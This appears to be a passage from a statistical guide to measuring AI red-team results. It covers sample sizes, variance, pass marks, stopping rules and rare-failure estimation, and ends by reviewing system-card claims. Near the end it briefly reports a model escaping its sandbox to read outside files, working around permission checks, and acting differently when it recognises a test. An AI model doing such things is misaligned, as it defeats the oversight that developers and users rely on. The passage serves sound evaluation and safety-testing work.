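Suppose the tester uses n_g goals, n_w phrasings of each goal, n_c campaigns with each phrasing and n_r scored outcomes per campaign. The variance of the measured success rate is then:

variance of the mean = σ²(g)/n_g + σ²(w)/(n_g × n_w) + σ²(c)/(n_g × n_w × n_c) + σ²(r)/(n_g × n_w × n_c × n_r)

The number of goals appears in every denominator, so adding goals reduces all four terms. Adding replays reduces only the last one.

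In the constructed example from the pilot study, the true success rate was 20% and the variance components were 0.040 for goals, 0.016 for phrasings, 0.048 for campaigns and 0.056 for replays. The table compares five designs. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way, in percentage points. The last column shows the margin from the usual binomial formula, which treats all outcomes as independent.

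| Design | Scored outcomes | 95% margin | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 goals, tried once | 50 | ±11.1 | ±11.1 |
| 50 goals, one attack each, ten replays | 500 | ±9.2 | ±3.5 |
| 50 goals, one phrasing, ten campaigns | 500 | ±7.1 | ±3.5 |
| 50 goals, five phrasings, two campaigns each | 500 | ±6.4 | ±3.5 |
| 500 goals, tried once | 500 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |

In the third design, for example, the variance is (0.040 + 0.016 + 0.048/10 + 0.056/10) / 50, or 0.00133. The standard error is 3.6 points, and 1.96 times that is 7.1 points.

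The last four designs all produce 500 outcomes, but the binomial formula is right only for the final one. The 500 outcomes from ten replays of each attack carry as much information as 73 goals tried once. If a tester reported that result as plus or minus 3.5 points, the interval would contain the true rate only 55% of the time, instead of 95%.

Spreading campaigns over several phrasings also protects against errors in the pilot's estimates. Suppose the pilot underestimated the phrasing component and overestimated the campaign component, and the true value of both is 0.032. The margin for ten campaigns with one phrasing then rises from 7.1 to 7.9 points, while the margin for five phrasings with two campaigns each rises only from 6.4 to 6.5.

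All these margins are for a claim about a larger population of goals. If the 50 goals are the only ones of interest, the first term of the formula disappears, and the same data from the five-phrasing design give a margin of ±3.2 points instead of ±6.4. The result then applies only to those 50 goals, not to how the target would do on others.

### Applying the margins to a pass mark

Suppose the target passes if its measured attack success rate is below 25%. Its true rate is 20%, so it should pass. With 50 goals tried once each, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the pass mark is only 0.88 standard errors above the true rate. By the normal approximation, the target would wrongly fail 18.8% of the time. Two teams that each draw their own 50 goals would reach different verdicts 30.6% of the time.

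To cut wrong failures to 5%, the tester needs a standard error of about 3.0 points. Trying 174 goals once each is enough to achieve this. Two teams would then disagree on the verdict 9.5% of the time.

With 50 goals and one phrasing of each, no number of campaigns is enough. Unlimited campaigns would still leave a variance of (0.040 + 0.016) / 50, and the test would wrongly fail the target 6.8% of the time. The tester could solve this by adding phrasings, but would need 20 per goal, which takes 1,000 campaigns instead of 174 even at one campaign per phrasing.

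The number of goals needed also depends heavily on how close the target's true rate is to the 25% pass mark. If the true rate were 24%, keeping wrong failures at 5% would take about 4,900 goals. At exactly 25%, the verdict is close to a coin toss however large the test is. A tester who finds a target this close to the mark should report the rate and its interval, because a pass or fail alone doesn't show how arbitrary the verdict is.

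The stricter rule from earlier passes a target only if its whole 95% interval lies below 25%. With 50 goals, a target passes only if attackers succeed on six or fewer, so a target with a true rate of 20% would pass only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 560 goals. The stricter rule protects users better, but a small test fails most targets under it, including many that are safe enough.

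### Variation that a whole run shares

The formula assumes that campaigns in the same run share only their goals and phrasings. If the provider's servers or the judge behave slightly differently on the day of the test, the results of every campaign in the run may shift together.

Suppose 0.0004 of the 0.056 residual is variation of this kind. That is only 0.25% of the variance of a single outcome, or a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, but adding goals doesn't reduce it. With 500 goals tried once, the variance becomes 0.1596/500 + 0.0004, and the margin grows from ±3.5 to ±5.3 points. Even with a million goals in the same run, the margin would be ±3.9. Only more runs reduce this part, but each run can be smaller. If the tester spreads the 500 goals over ten days, 50 each day, the margin is ±3.7 for the same number of campaigns.

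As with a biased judge, ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as such a test grows. Messing showed this with language models judging matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With one judge and one wording of its instructions, nominal 95% intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

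The totals from a few runs give a poor estimate of the variance between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suggests using the results on individual questions instead. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each and estimated the run-to-run variance both ways. The estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on how much the answers to each question varied. A red-team tester with five runs should therefore keep the outcome for every goal in every run.

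Only the estimate from the run totals includes variation shared by the goals within a run. If the totals vary much more than the estimate from individual goals predicts, something that differs between runs is probably affecting many goals at once. With only a handful of runs, this comparison can detect such an effect only if it is large.

### Dividing a budget between campaigns and replays

Replays reduce the variance less than new campaigns do, but they may be much cheaper. Let A be the cost of producing an attack and B the cost of one scored outcome, which means sending the attack to the target and judging the result. A campaign with m scored outcomes then costs A + mB. Its average outcome has variance V + σ²(r)/m, where V is everything that varies from one campaign to the next apart from the replays. For a fixed budget, the variance of the overall mean is proportional to the product of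 these two expressions, and it is smallest when:

m = √(A/B × σ²(r)/V)

If every campaign uses a new goal, V is the sum of the goal, phrasing and campaign components, which is 0.104 in the example. If the goals and phrasings are fixed, V is only the campaign component, 0.048, so replays are more useful.

Suppose an attack costs 95 cents to produce, each scored outcome costs 5 cents, and every campaign has a new goal. The best number of outcomes per attack is √(19 × 0.056/0.104), or about 3. With a budget of $500, the tester could try 500 goals with one outcome each, for a margin of ±3.5 points, or 454 goals with three outcomes each, for ±3.2. With ten outcomes each, the budget would cover only 344 goals, and the margin would again be ±3.5. Replays improve precision only slightly, even though they cost little, because replay variance is only 35% of the total.

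Replaying a whole conversation costs about as much as running the target and judge did in the original campaign. If the attacker cost about as much as those two combined, A and B are about equal and the formula gives less than one outcome per campaign, so the tester should skip replays after the pilot. Resampling only the decisive reply usually costs much less.

The same reasoning applies to goals, which someone has to write and check. Trying many goals once each is the best design only when goals are cheap. If a new goal costs 12 times as much as a campaign with a fresh phrasing, the best number of campaigns per goal is √(12 × 0.120/0.040), or 6. Running six campaigns on each of 50 goals then costs about the same as running one on each of 69, but the margin is ±6.8 points instead of ±9.4.

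*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a simpler rule for ordinary question-and-answer tests, which is to repeat each question until averaging its answers makes the run-to-run variance small compared with the variance between questions. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third compared with one answer, four by half and six by five ninths. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

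Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to avoid repeated runs. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero would always get a question right if it had been right more than half the time before, and would otherwise always get it wrong. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one answer per question is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating the questions no longer improves it.

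When a test has several facets, the easiest method is to calculate the standard error for many possible designs and compare their costs. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* describes this as an optimisation problem, in which the tester looks for the combination of items and raters that gives the highest generalizability coefficient for a given budget. If the test has a pass mark, the tester would minimise the standard error instead.

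Messing projected the standard error for 360 designs of a safety benchmark whose 141 responses were already fixed. Compared with one judge and one wording of the instructions, using three judges with three wordings each cut the projected error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-judge, one-wording design. The benchmark had no attacker, so red-team testers can use the same method but can't assume the same figures apply.

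### Comparing two targets

To compare two targets, the tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size. Testers usually choose 80% power and a 5% risk of finding a difference when the targets are equally safe.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes for their coding agents. For the difference between two agents' average scores, the required number of runs per agent is:

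n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, Δ is the difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. In their data, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs at the smallest σ and 51 at the largest.

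The results for individual problems explain why the scores vary so much. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were mixed on more than a third of the problems.

The figure of 9 runs doesn't apply to a small red-team test, because each of those runs contains 500 problems. In the constructed example, reruns of 500 goals with one phrasing each would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would again take 9 runs. With 50 goals, the standard deviation would be 4.6 points, and detecting the same difference would take 82 runs. Four runs of the 50 goals would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

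The calculation also applies only to the 500 problems in the test. Both agents face the same problems in every run, so the choice of problems adds nothing to σ. For a claim about other problems of the same kind, the tester has to include the variation between problems, which repeated runs don't reduce. Suppose two targets have the variance components of the constructed example, and half the variance due to goals and phrasings is common to both. With 500 goals, even unlimited runs wouldn't give the tester 80% power to detect a difference of less than about 3 points.

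Using the same goals for both targets makes the comparison more precise, because shared differences in difficulty cancel. Miller's formula for the number of questions in such a paired test includes both sources of variation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / Δ²

In this formula, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models. For each model, σ² is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of those answers. The table applies the formula to two targets with true success rates of 25% and 15%, again assuming that half the variance comes from goals and phrasings common to both.

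| Design | Goals per target | Campaigns per target |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals, one campaign each | 252 | 252 |
| Same goals, one campaign each | 208 | 208 |
| Different goals, five campaigns each | 121 | 605 |
| Same goals, five campaigns each | 77 | 385 |

Pairing reduces the number of goals needed by only 17% when each goal has one campaign, because the attacker's luck against one target is independent of its luck against the other and doesn't cancel. With five campaigns per goal, much of that luck averages out, and pairing reduces the number of goals by 36%. However, this takes more campaigns in total, so repetition is worthwhile mainly when goals are scarce.

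Wang found the same pattern on a larger scale. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that each gave one answer per question would need to differ by about 11 points for statistical significance. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In the constructed example, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 times as large, so the rule would make the comparison look too precise. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, where models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. Red-team targets may be less alike in which attacks work on them.

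*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed less than half as many questions. The paper also describes a common mistake with sample-size calculators that give the number of questions per model for an unpaired test. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models, to adjust for pairing, gives only half the required number. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

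If a difference is real, two independent teams using a test with 80% power would both detect it 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. For them to agree 90% of the time, the test needs about 95% power, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference between Bjarnason and colleagues' agents from 9 to 15.

A barely significant difference is even less stable. In Kotawala's example, two older models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions (p = 0.049). If that is the true difference, a repeat with the same number of questions would be significant only about half the time.

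Safety benchmarks often have far less than 80% power. Kaur calculates that a set of 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a difference between two models with harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. If such a test finds no significant difference, the developer can't conclude that the models are equally safe.

### When the tester may stop early

All these calculations assume that the tester decides in advance how many campaigns to run. A tester who runs a few, looks at the result and continues only if it is disappointing has several opportunities to get the desired verdict by chance.

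Suppose attacks on a target have a true success rate of 30%, and the target passes a test if the measured rate is below 25%. It would pass a single test of 50 goals 22% of the time. If the developer ran up to five such tests, each with new goals, and stopped at the first pass, the target would pass 72% of the time. If the developer instead pooled all five tests, for a total of 250 goals, it would pass only about 4% of the time. The developer may therefore run more tests after a failure, but has to decide in advance how many and count them all.

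Choosing the best of several completed runs has a similar effect. *AMT-X* gives the success rate for all three of its runs, but its detailed results by model and category come only from the run with the highest rate. It discloses this and warns that it didn't check whether the patterns hold in the other two runs. When three runs differ only by chance, the highest rate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true rate.

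Testing repeatedly as results accumulate also raises the chance of a false difference. If two targets are equally safe, a single comparison at the 5% significance level wrongly shows a difference 5% of the time. A tester who checks after each fifth of the data comes in, and stops at the first significant result, wrongly finds one about 14% of the time. One correction is to plan the five checks in advance and use a significance level of about 1.6% at each.

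Anytime-valid tests let the tester check the results as often as they like. They work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the targets are equally safe. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new pair of outcomes, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop and report a difference as soon as it does.

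This freedom makes it harder to reach a conclusion. On a benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a test of fixed size. In simulations with a true difference of 2.4 points, where a fixed test would need 2,362 questions, the anytime-valid test stopped after anywhere from about 1,000 to 5,000.

The tester can also stop early without any correction once the remaining campaigns can't change the verdict. With 50 goals and a pass mark of 25%, the target has failed as soon as 13 attacks succeed, and it has passed as soon as 38 fail. The success rate from a stopped test is biased, so a tester who also wants to report the rate should finish the test.

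### Why published advice ranges from 3 to 30 repeats

Recommended numbers of repeats differ so much because the researchers behind them repeated different things to support different claims.

| Recommendation | What varies between repeats | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answers (Larsen) | The target's sampling, plus some judge noise | What label a request usually gets |
| 9 or 36 runs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | The agent's sampling and its environment | One agent is 2 points, or 1 point, better on 500 fixed tasks |
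| 10 runs (Gautam and colleagues) | Attacker, target and judge together | One model is safer than another on a fixed set of scenarios |
| 30 runs (*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*) | The attacker | How reliably an attacker exploits one server |

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* also used three repeats, but to check whether the results of single runs were stable. The paper relies on its full set of 320 tasks per model to make the overall rates stable. This is reasonable for reruns of the same tasks, but it doesn't show that the rates would hold for other tasks or phrasings.

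*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends 30 runs, meaning 30 campaigns against a single server. That gives a 92% chance of seeing at least once the failure that affected 8% of Gemini's runs, but leaves a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points around GPT-4o-mini's 56% success rate. Running 30 campaigns for each of 50 red-team goals, with one phrasing per goal, would take 1,500 campaigns. In the constructed example, the margin would then be ±6.8 points, nearly twice as wide as with 500 goals tried once each.

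*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, shows how unreliable a fixed number of runs can be. Its first version recommended set numbers of runs, based on generalizability coefficients of 0.58 with 5 runs, 0.74 with 10 and 0.81 with 15. Żatuchin later found that these figures came from synthetic data and withdrew the recommendation. With the real data, five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 for telling apart 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) for telling apart five versions of one question. The low coefficient is another case of range restriction, since the versions hardly differed in how many brands the model named.

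Żatuchin now recommends running a pilot and using the formula n = 4 × residual variance / variance between the things compared, where n is the number of runs needed for a coefficient of 0.80. Suppose a red-team tester wants to know which goals the target is most vulnerable to, using one phrasing of each. In the constructed example, the variance between goals is 0.040 + 0.016 = 0.056 and the residual variance is 0.048 + 0.056 = 0.104, so the tester needs 8 campaigns per goal (7.4 rounded up). For the 25% pass mark, one campaign per goal was enough, provided there were 174 goals.

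## Interpreting a test that found no successful attack

When every attack fails, calculations based on the measured success rate can wrongly suggest that there is no uncertainty. At a rate of 0%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the target can't be broken. Resampling the goals doesn't help, because every sample contains only failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, includes a result with no successes, for which resampling gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The exact binomial method puts the upper limit at 3.6%.

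### How many clean attempts rule out a given rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n. A tester who accepts an error probability of α can rule out a rate of q or more once (1 − q)^n is no larger than α. Solving for n gives:

n = ln α / ln(1 − q)

For a success rate q of 1% and an α of 0.05, ln α / ln(1 − q) is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean attempts (attempts with no successful attack), in line with Kaur's figure of about 300. An α of 0.01 requires 459. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q when q is small, n clean attempts rule out rates above roughly 3/n at an α of 0.05, which is called the rule of three. For 40 clean attempts, the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact limit is 7.2%. These limits are one-sided, and the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher. For 100 clean attempts,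 it is 3.6% instead of 3.0%.

A small test can easily find no failures even in a system that sometimes fails. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examines how a model reacts when its tools fail at preset rates. At the three lowest rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), no failures occurred in any of 90 test conditions with up to 50 trials each. Even at 0.1%, a condition with 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failure.

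A test that found no successful attack is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some successes. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 23.6% of them. At that miss rate, ruling out a true success rate of 1% takes 391 attempts with no detected success, instead of the 299 needed with a judge that misses none.

### Why repeated attempts at the same goals count for less

The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose attackers always succeed on 5% of goals and never on the rest. A test of 30 randomly chosen goals then has a 21.5% chance (0.95^30) of finding no successful attack, whether the attacker tries each goal once or ten times. A tester who treated the ten tries per goal as independent would count 300 failed attempts and report a success rate below 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

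The table compares this target with one on which every attempt at every goal has an independent 5% chance of success.

| Design | Chance of a clean test if 5% of goals always break | Chance of a clean test if every attempt has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 goals, one attempt each | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 30 goals, ten attempts each | 21.5% | 0.00002% |
| 300 goals, one attempt each | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

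Testers don't know in advance which kind of target they have, so it is safest to spread the attempts over as many goals as possible. If each goal is drawn at random and tried once, the chance that all n attempts fail is exactly (1 − q)^n, where q is the average success rate across goals, however much the goals differ. Repeating goals instead of adding new ones can raise this chance but never lower it.

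Repeated attempts at the same goal count in full if the claim covers only the goals in the test. Suppose a tester makes eight independent attempts at each of 40 goals, and all of them fail. These 320 failures rule out an average success rate per attempt above 0.93% on those 40 goals. For the larger population that the goals came from, the upper limit is 7.2%, because the tester has sampled only 40 goals.

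When there are no new goals left to test, the next priority is new phrasings, then fresh campaigns, then replays, as when measuring a rate. Spreading the campaigns over several days also helps, since a temporary filter at the provider could make a whole day's attacks fail.

### What a clean result covers

A test that finds no successful attack limits the estimated success rate only for the attacker and budget tested. Jain and colleagues' attacker failed in all 36 campaigns when it couldn't see its earlier attempts, which gives an upper limit of 8% if the campaigns were independent. When it could see them, it succeeded in 13 of 36 campaigns, so the 8% limit doesn't apply to the attacker with a history.

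In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test whether fresh AI agents can match a research result without seeing the experiments that led to it. They define a trial by the agent's model, information, budget and method of choosing its final answer. On each of two datasets, all 96 agents failed, which gives an upper limit of 4.7% on the success rate at an α of 0.01. If 1% of agents with the same setup could match the result, 96 trials would include a success only 61.9% of the time. A red-team test of this size can therefore easily miss an attack that exists.

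An attacker may also fail because the test is broken. Ning and colleagues ran 45 control sessions for each dataset to check that agents could read and write files. A red-team tester can also run the same attacker against a target with a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, its failure in the original test is weak evidence that the original target is secure.

### What to use instead of variance components

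Estimates of variance components are of little use when nearly every attack fails, because one or two successes determine them all. Suppose that in the earlier pilot, one of the 360 attacks works in all four replays and every other attack fails. Analysis of variance then assigns all the variance to campaigns and none to goals, phrasings or replays. If one more campaign with the same phrasing had worked in all its replays, the analysis would have assigned half the variance to phrasings. The tester can't plan a larger test with estimates that depend so heavily on one campaign.

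Graded severity scores contain more information than a count of successes. With a cut-off of 5 on Petri's ten-point scale, two targets may both show no successful attacks even though one mostly scores 1 and the other often scores 4. The tester can estimate variance components for the scores and see whether near misses depend more on the phrasing or on the attacker seed. This only helps if higher scores mean that the target is closer to failing. A target that discusses a dangerous topic in general terms may score 4 every time without ever giving instructions.

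Some failures have no obvious intermediate steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. A useful score would have to rise before the deletion, and training a model to produce such a score requires examples of the deletion, which almost never occurs.

A Bayesian limit lets the tester include what they already know. If a beta distribution with parameters a and b describes the plausible success rates before the test, n failed attempts change b to b + n. Starting from a = 1 and b = 1, which treats all rates as equally plausible, 40 failed attempts give a 95% upper limit of 7.0%, almost the same as the exact limit. Starting from a = 1 and b = 99, the same result gives a limit of 2.1%. But that prior already implied a limit of 3.0% before any testing, so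 the report should show the limits from before and after the test. The Bayesian calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so repeated attempts at the same goals overstate the evidence here too.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% isn't enough for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day, and ruling out that rate directly would take about 3 million attempts without a failure.

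Liu and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by favouring unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure. They start many responses to one prompt, each with an equal weight. At intervals, they group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to end in failure, then give every group about the same number of continuations. They split a response's weight among its copies, so each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the combined weight of the responses that end in failure. It equals the true probability on average, however the responses are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it noisier, and a single estimate can still be zero.

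*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of samples reach the first level of a score, 10% of those reach the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. The paper tests this method on very small models with one to four layers. Some competing methods estimated the probability as zero when their search found no failure. Another tended to overestimate, but it could score better than the paper's method when underestimates were penalised heavily. A heavy penalty is reasonable for a safety test, because an underestimate may lead someone to release a dangerous model.

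Yang and colleagues change the model's weights until the failure becomes common, then correct the estimate for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10 million times, each occurrence in the altered model counts as one millionth of a failure. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But if the altered model doesn't produce some kinds of failure that the original can, the estimate will usually be too low.

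The methods from Liu and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues both hold the prompt fixed, so they can replace replays but not campaigns. They also require control over how the model generates text or access to its weights, which outside testers often lack.

Jones and colleagues used a set of prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which works even if the answer never appears. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest score in the larger set.

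Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to estimate the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Other forecasts estimated how often prompts would produce a harmful keyword with high probability, in cases where the test set was too small to expect even one such prompt. Their average error was only a factor of six or seven.

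These forecasts assume that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test and that nobody adapts their prompts to the model's replies. Without token probabilities, the tester has to sample many answers per prompt and can make a forecast only if some of them are harmful.

Predictions of success after many attempts at a goal have the same limitation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared several prediction methods on mathematics, coding and jailbreak data. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The best predictions came from modelling success rates across goals with a beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues also did. Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving each new attempt to the goal with the fewest successes so far, because easy goals provide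 little information about what thousands of attempts would achieve. Their method assumes a fixed chance of success per attempt, so it doesn't apply to attackers that learn from earlier failures. They took 10,000 samples per goal, so they couldn't check rates below about one in 10,000.

If no attempt succeeds on any goal, the best-fitting distribution puts every success rate at zero and predicts no successes after any number of attempts. Even when some goals break, the success rates for the others remain uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a test with 100 attempts per goal can't measure rates between zero and 1%. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that many goals survived 100 attempts while others broke almost every time, and a single beta distribution couldn't describe both groups. Adding a group of goals that never break improves the fit, but the size of this group is partly a guess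 because a breakable goal can also survive the test. A goal with a 0.5% success rate has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of breaking within 1,000.

### Counting distinct weaknesses as runs accumulate

Repeating a run can also increase coverage, the number of distinct weaknesses found so far. The clearest data on how coverage grows come from attacks on ordinary software. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known weaknesses. No agent found them all in a single run. Merging the findings of three runs nearly doubled the share of known weaknesses found by one agent, Strix running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

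Merging runs also accumulates false alarms, since each new one lengthens the merged list while repeat findings of the same weakness add nothing. For PentAGI, another agent running on the same model, merging three runs lowered the share of real findings so much that its overall score fell below the average for single runs. A finding that isn't on the list of known weaknesses could still be real, because that list may be incomplete. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings and update the list of known weaknesses.

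In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the security patches for 100 weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked it to trigger each weakness in an unpatched version. The agent triggered 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. It triggered 11 only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so it triggered 63 at least once. Pu and colleagues then reran only the cases that had failed. The third run added one success, bringing the total to 64, and further runs added none.

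After two runs, a tester could have predicted this plateau with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The second run found 52 weaknesses, including 45 of the 56 from the first run, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the weaknesses the agent could readily trigger, there would be 52 / 0.80, or about 65, of them. All 100 weaknesses were real and exploitable, but the curve levelled off once the agent had found those it could readily trigger, leaving 36 undiscovered. Without the list of 100, a tester might have taken the plateau as a sign that almost nothing remained.

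The estimate also assumes that the agent is equally likely to find each weakness within its reach. Weaknesses that are very unlikely to be found hardly affect the overlap between two runs, so the method tends to miss them. More advanced estimators use the number of items seen only once to predict how many remain unseen. In tests on word counts from Shakespeare and Google's text collections, *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) found that such estimators became less consistent the further ahead they predicted. They are therefore better for deciding whether one more run is worthwhile than for predicting what a hundred more would find. The tester should first remove false alarms, because these often appear only once and make the number of undiscovered weaknesses look larger.

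Even after a plateau, the same agent may find more weaknesses if it is run again. One run that triggered none of the 36 remaining kernel weaknesses is compatible with an average success rate of up to 8% per attempt. If the rate were 8% for each weakness, 20 more runs would trigger about 80% of them.

The remaining weaknesses may also be alike. In the first run, the agent triggered 64% of ordinary weaknesses but only 29% of those that depend on the precise timing of simultaneous operations. Pu and colleagues suggest looking for these timing-dependent weaknesses by combining the agent with other techniques, such as fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. That combination would be a different attacker, so coverage could start rising again.

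## What published red-team results report

To decide how far to trust a published red-team result, a reader needs to know how many goals the attackers tried, how many times they tried each one, and how many mistakes the judge makes. Developers publish most of their results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found.

### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer requests and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic names the version it used in each test, which matters because an attack on Fable has to get past safeguards that Mythos lacks. The model also handled harmful requests better when its system message included the safety instructions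 that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, so an attack success rate measured without them doesn't apply to the chat product.

The card's executive summary contains examples of all four kinds of claim described earlier, plus a report of finding nothing.

| Claim in the summary | Kind of claim | What a reader needs to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| In an outside partner's test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it | Existence | A confirmed account of the incident |
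| Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Rate | The number of completions and the share of cases the monitor misses |
| A version without safeguards scored in the range of a risk threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold | The standard error and the distance from the threshold |
| Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 in an automated audit | Comparison | The standard error of the difference on the same scenarios |
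| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | Absence | The attackers, their budget and the number of attempts |

Anthropic treats the manipulation result as inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and uses simulated people instead of real ones. More runs wouldn't solve either problem, so calling the result inconclusive is more informative than reporting a narrow interval would have been.

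Anthropic released the successors to these models ten weeks later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines one figure from their card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of the automated audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

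The scale and cut-off are clear, but the uncertainty of the comparison depends on the number of transcripts. Anthropic would have needed about 370 independent transcripts per model for the gap between 43% and 36% to be just significant at the 5% level. It would have needed more if several transcripts came from the same scenario.

A larger problem, which cheema also raises, is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If awareness prevented every failure in those 43% of transcripts and the others were typical, the measured failure rate would be only 57% of the rate without awareness. There may also be no bias.

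OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, which helps readers judge whether the model could have learned to pass similar scenarios.

In a separate safety overview, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming. The statement gives no figures and refers readers to the card. Without the size of the difference, the claim is hard to use when choosing a model, because a half-point difference matters much less than a 20-point one.

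A developer's choice of prompts can also change what a rate means. For a jailbreak test in the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed prompts that all its models had consistently handled safely, because scores on the full set were too close to perfect. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the filter removes 700. A model that fails on 30 of the remaining 300 scores 97% on the full set and 90% on the filtered one. A reader can't compare that 90% with another developer's score on the full set.

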